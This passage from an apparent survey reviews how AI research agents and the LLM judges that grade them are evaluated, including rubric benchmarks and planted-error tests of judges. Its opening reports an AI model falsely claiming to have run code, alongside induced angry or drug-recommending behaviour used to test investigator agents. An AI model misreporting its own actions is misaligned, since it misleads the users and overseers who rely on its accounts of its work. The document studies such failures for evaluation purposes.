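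Natural behaviours can serve as test cases if someone has already found them by other means. An earlier study searched a very large number of prompts and found some that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, falsely claim to have run code, but none that made it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues then trained the model on blatant examples of each behaviour while updating only 5% of the adjustable parameters. The model reached 64% of its full-training score for false claims about running code and 0% for the other two behaviours.

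This method could help an investigator test a suspicion, but the investigator must already have one to write the training examples. The answer key is also less certain than it would be for a planted behaviour. A prompt that triggers the false claim proves that the behaviour exists, but a search that finds no angry replies may have missed them.

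## Testing the AI judges that grade agents' work

LLM judges supplied much of the evidence in the earlier cases. One judge rejected a third of the many-analyst runs. When a second judge regraded 30 research papers, it passed twice as many on integrity as the first had. Researchers can test a judge by inserting an error into a report and checking whether the judge lowers its score, much as they test an investigator agent by planting something for it to find.

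### Grading a long report with a rubric

A research report has no single right answer, so evaluators usually have an LLM judge score it on each criterion in a rubric. DeepResearch Bench, a widely used benchmark from 2025, has 100 tasks in 22 fields and uses two metrics, RACE and FACT. RACE compares a report with a reference report on comprehensiveness, insight, readability and how well it follows instructions. A language model writes the detailed criteria and their weights. A score of 50 means that the judge rated the two reports equally. FACT counts citations and checks whether the cited pages support the claims. DEER, another benchmark from 2025, also grades whether a report offers enough evidence.

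The best systems now score slightly above the reference reports. *A Tale of Two Graphs* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports a RACE score of 53.1 for its own system, DualGraph, running on GPT-5, and 52.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep research agent. But a high RACE score does not imply accurate citations. DualGraph's citation accuracy was 57.6%. Claude 3.5 with web search had the highest citation accuracy in the comparison, 93.8%, but a RACE score of only 34.3. It made about nine supported citations per report, compared with about 80 for DualGraph. Shi and colleagues add that FACT checks each citation separately, which understates accuracy when a claim combines several sources.

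Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ResearchRubrics*, object that this method is circular, because language models write both the criteria and the reference reports. They had people write the criteria instead. This took more than 2,800 hours and produced 2,593 criteria for 101 tasks. Each criterion has a weight $w_i$ between −5 and 5, with negative weights for faults. The judge sets $m_i$ to 1 if the report fully meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

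$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

One task asks whether social media has done more good than harm. Three of its criteria are whether the report covers at least five areas of society (+5), mentions a policy response (+3), and makes blanket claims about mental health without citations (−4). A report that meets the first, misses the second and partly meets the third scores 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 out of 8, or 37.5%. If the judge can answer only yes or no, "partly" counts as no, so the report loses no points for the third criterion and its score rises to 62.5%.

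Sharma and colleagues tested three deep research agents. Gemini's scored highest, with 67.7% when the judge could give partial credit and 61.5% when it couldn't. Many failures involved implicit requirements, such as mentioning a treatment's side effects when the user asks only how it works.

The wording of a criterion strongly affects how well the judge agrees with people. Adding short examples raised agreement by one to three points. When a language model rewrote the criteria at greater length, agreement fell by about 20 points, to little better than guessing.

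### A judge that can look things up

A rubric doesn't help a judge that lacks the facts to apply it. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with 20 questions whose answers change quickly, such as whether TikTok is legal in the US. For each question, they generated one report from current information (December 2025) and others that simulated knowledge ending in January 2025 or January 2024. On DeepResearch Bench, the current reports scored 50.02 for comprehensiveness and those 11 months out of date scored 50.04.

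They give the evaluator the same kinds of tools as the agent it grades. Before reading any report, an agent in the evaluator researches the question and writes a list of yes-or-no checks on key facts, along with plans for testing a report's reasoning. Other components then grade the report, and one of them searches for evidence on the report's claims without relying on its citations. People rated the quality of the fact checks 0.92 out of 1, compared with 0.79 for checks written by a language model without tools. For the reasoning tests, the ratings were 0.93 and 0.70. The evaluator's scores fell as reports became outdated or as the researchers inserted more factual errors, while scores from existing benchmarks hardly changed. An evaluator that searches the web can still accept the same false page as the agent that wrote the report.

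### Measuring what a report leaves out

*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) focuses on omissions. It starts from a Wikipedia article, such as the one on the temperance movement, and follows links for up to three steps to build a tree of related subjects. Each link becomes a criterion, which a report meets if it covers the relation between the two linked subjects. The benchmark has 144 tasks with about 306 criteria each, and the agent sees only the question.

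The scoring depends on where the covered relations lie in the tree. Let $x(v)$ be 1 if the report covers the link leading to subject $v$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\bar{B}(v)$ be the average breadth of the subjects below it. The breadth of $v$ is then

$$B(v) = 0.6\,x(v) + 0.4\,\bar{B}(v).$$

A report that covers the link to a subject but only two of the five final subjects below it gets 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.76. A separate depth score gives more weight to the best-developed lines of inquiry and reduces credit for material beyond a gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, so great depth can't fully make up for weak breadth. Claude Opus 5 scored highest at 57.0%, followed by Grok 4.5 at 51.0% and OpenAI's o3 Deep Research at 49.5%.

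These scores measure coverage, so adding a false statement doesn't lower a report's score. They also depend on length. When the researchers asked for about 1,200 words, Qwen3.8 Max's reports shrank by nearly half and its score fell from 49.1% to 43.3%. The same model scored 36.5% in a harness with ordinary web search and 47.9% in one that searched only Wikipedia. The harnesses differed in other ways, but searching Wikipedia probably helped because the criteria came from it.

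Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the questions and criteria, so the benchmark might favour other Claude models. On ten tasks, Opus 5 led Grok 4.5 by 5.6 points. When the researchers had Kimi K2.6 rebuild the benchmark from the same starting articles, the lead shrank to 2.6 points. Ten tasks are too few to tell how much of Opus 5's lead came from having a Claude model write the benchmark.

### Planting one error at a time

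All these scores depend on the judge noticing what is wrong with a report. In *Time to REFLECT* (2026), researchers at Yale and IBM tested 14 models as judges. They took trajectories and reports from research agents, including Tongyi DeepResearch, and had a language model insert one error into each copy without changing anything else. The errors are of 17 types, in three groups:

| Group | Pairs | Example of an inserted error |
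|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | A plan for explaining marginal tax rates now cites an invented study of how many taxpayers get theirs wrong |
| Tool use | 132 | The agent credits a claim to a retrieved source that does not support it |
| Final report | 200 | Leaves sprayed with "selenate" to enrich a crop with selenium are now sprayed with "selenite", a different compound |

Two annotators checked that the edited version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other serious fault. Their agreement was strong (Cohen's kappa = 0.86). The originals may contain other errors, but these appear in both versions.

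In the main test, the judge scores the two versions separately, so it never sees them side by side. It succeeds if it gives the original a strictly higher score. If $S(x_i)$ is its score for the original in pair $i$ and $S(\tilde{x}_i)$ is its score for the faulty version, its accuracy over $N$ pairs is

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[S(x_i) > S(\tilde{x}_i)\right],$$

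where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. These are the results for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Reasoning (%) | Tool use (%) | Final report (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.1 | 34.8 | 43.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 28.0 | 32.5 |
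| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 39.5 |

No judge did best on all three groups. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven or eight points, so the top scores for reports are effectively tied. GPT-5.4 recognised that an agent had chosen the wrong tool in 10 of 11 cases. Judges had more trouble with claims that a source didn't support or that no source contained. The best judge on those pairs, Opus 4.7, succeeded on 51.9% of them.

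### Why a score below 50% can beat guessing

Most of these judges picked the original less than half the time, but that doesn't necessarily make them worse than a coin toss, because this rule counts equal scores as a miss and a coin toss always picks one version. Qwen3-32B's score of zero on reasoning almost certainly means that it kept giving both versions the same score, because always scoring the faulty version higher would require detecting the errors.

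Ties also make it hard to rank the judges. The rubric for trajectories has four scores, each from 1 to 5. A judge that chose them at random would tie about 10% of the time and rate the original higher about 45% of the time, which is almost exactly GPT-OSS-120B's result on reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B wasn't necessarily guessing, but its accuracy doesn't rule that out.

Suppose one judge rates the original higher in 45 of 100 pairs and the faulty version higher in 45. A second judge rates the original higher in 19 pairs, the faulty version higher in one, and the two equally in the other 80. The first judge's accuracy is 45% and the second's is 19%, but only the second judge's scores help identify the better version. Opus 4.7 could be like the second judge on reasoning, but checking this would require knowing how often each judge rated the faulty version higher, which can't be worked out from the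 accuracy figures.

A tie can also be reasonable when the error is minor. One inserted error changes "admits" to "admit" in a report on differential equations, and a careful human grader might notice it and still give the report the same mark out of five. The test measures whether a score responds to an error, so a judge asked to list a report's errors might find more of them. An invented study or the wrong chemical, however, ought to lower a score for accuracy.

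### Showing the judge where to look

Judges did much better when they scored a single step or passage instead of a whole trajectory or report. These are the results with a rubric, in per cent:

| Judge | Whole trajectory | One reasoning step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
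| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |

The researchers' explanation is that a local error is easier to miss in a long text than when the judge grades one step at a time. But errors that depend on context, such as a report drifting off its topic, were easier to recognise in the full text.

This probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use, where nobody knows which step contains the error. The judge would have to score every step and could raise a false alarm on any sound one. The test doesn't measure these false alarms. In a trajectory of 100 sound steps, a judge that wrongly objects to 2% of them would raise two false alarms on average.

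Removing the rubric also lowered accuracy on the passages, from 55.3% to 34.8% for GPT-5.4 and from 56.9% to 23.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of the drop may come from ties, which are more common with a single whole-number score than with an average of several scores. Removing the rubric made almost no difference to these two judges on reasoning steps.

The most accurate judges compared the two versions directly and wrote out their reasoning first, but they also cost more. Direct comparison is easier because the versions differ only where the error is. A person checking a real report, however, has no error-free version to compare it with.

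Direct comparison is closer to how a system picks the best of several attempts, but those attempts differ in many ways and the judge has to choose among more than two. When the researchers mixed an original with four to seven faulty versions, judges gave the original the top score less often than they had preferred it to a single faulty version, especially for trajectories. Some decline is inevitable because the original has to beat all the faulty versions at once.

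### Why people approve of the same judges

Shi and colleagues got a much more reassuring result. They asked five people with research experience to review an LLM judge's scores on ten reports from DeepResearch Bench. After reading each report and its reference report, the annotators marked the judge's score and explanation for each of 254 criteria as reasonable or unreasonable. Of the annotators' 1,270 marks, 1,238 (97.5%) were "reasonable". Shi and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the judge is reliable.

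The two results are compatible, because a judge could pass this review perfectly and still fail the planted-error test completely. Suppose it gives the selenate report 8 out of 10 for accuracy, with a sensible explanation, and gives the selenite version the same score for the same reasons. An annotator who doesn't know the chemistry would find both scores reasonable, but the planted-error test would count this as a miss because the score didn't change.

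Finding a score plausible is easier than noticing a hidden error. The annotators had read the reports, but their task was to assess the judge's scores and explanations, not to grade the reports or look for errors themselves. A 7 and an 8 can both be reasonable, so they could accept a score they would not have given. They could also miss the same errors as the judge. Experts in the *DeepFact* study missed many of the errors planted in reports on their own subjects.

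The few objections suggest that the five annotators rarely saw the same problem. The 32 objections covered 29 criteria, so at least 26 of those criteria drew an objection from only one annotator. The annotators' agreement with each other was high, at 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect, mainly because they seldom objected.

A stricter test is to have people grade the reports and compare their verdicts with the judge's. Sharma and colleagues did this with nine experts. They measured agreement by macro F1, which combines a judge's false alarms and misses into a score for each verdict and averages those scores, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The three AI judges scored between 0.72 and 0.76 when verdicts were yes or no, but only between 0.53 and 0.57 when a third verdict was added for partial credit.

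Sharma and colleagues conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without making the grades more informative. But much of the gap between two-verdict and three-verdict scores may arise because random guessing scores about 0.5 with two verdicts and 0.33 with three, if all verdicts are equally common.

For DRBench Pro, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave yes-or-no verdicts and reached an agreement score of 0.893. Agreement was probably higher partly because the questions were simpler. Checking whether a report mentions a relation takes less judgement than deciding whether it makes a blanket claim, and the judge doesn't need to know whether the report is right.

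### Tests with newer judges

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were among the newest judges in the *REFLECT* test, and their developers have since released stronger models. Other researchers have planted errors in ways that avoid some of *REFLECT*'s weaknesses. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), the researchers changed a value in the passages the answering model read, so that the model made the error itself. The judges (GPT-5.4, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash) then saw the original passages and had to notice that the answer contradicted them.

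*When Rubrics Fail* (2026) excludes trivial errors by requiring that each inserted error could plausibly change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. GPT-5.6 Luna checks whether the errors meet this requirement, and a clinician also reviews them. The model is validating test cases, so this does not show that it would find the errors unaided.

A judge's access to evidence may matter as much as the choice of model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) reports a test in which judges graded correct and faulty versions of the same run by agents that work with patient records. Judges needed the records system's responses to catch errors that the final answer could hide. Adding the agent's reasoning helped little, and medical models were not necessarily better judges than general ones. The need for the system's responses fits the earlier finding that judges caught more failures in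 research projects when they could open the data, logs and code.

### From a score to a decision

A judge's average score over many reports is more trustworthy than its score for a single report. Huang, Yan and colleagues had three experts rate 72 reports by six agents and compared the ratings with their benchmark's scores. Within each task, the experts' and the benchmark's rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 for overall quality. So a judge can rank agents much as experts do even if it misses many individual errors. But averaging doesn't remove a bias that affects every report. If a judge always fails to detect outdated facts, an agent that relies on old pages will keep its high score no matter how many reports are averaged.

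Even a fairly good judge misses many of the errors in a single report. If a report contains four false claims and the judge has an independent 50% chance of catching each one, it has about a 6% chance of catching all four, and on average two will remain after the writer corrects everything it flagged. A specific objection is more useful than the score because the reader can check it against the source.

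Users can test a judge on their own material by taking carefully checked reports, changing a figure in one, swapping two citations in another, and leaving some unaltered to see how often the judge raises a false alarm. A small trial gives only a rough estimate. If the judge catches 15 of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate for errors of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 89%.
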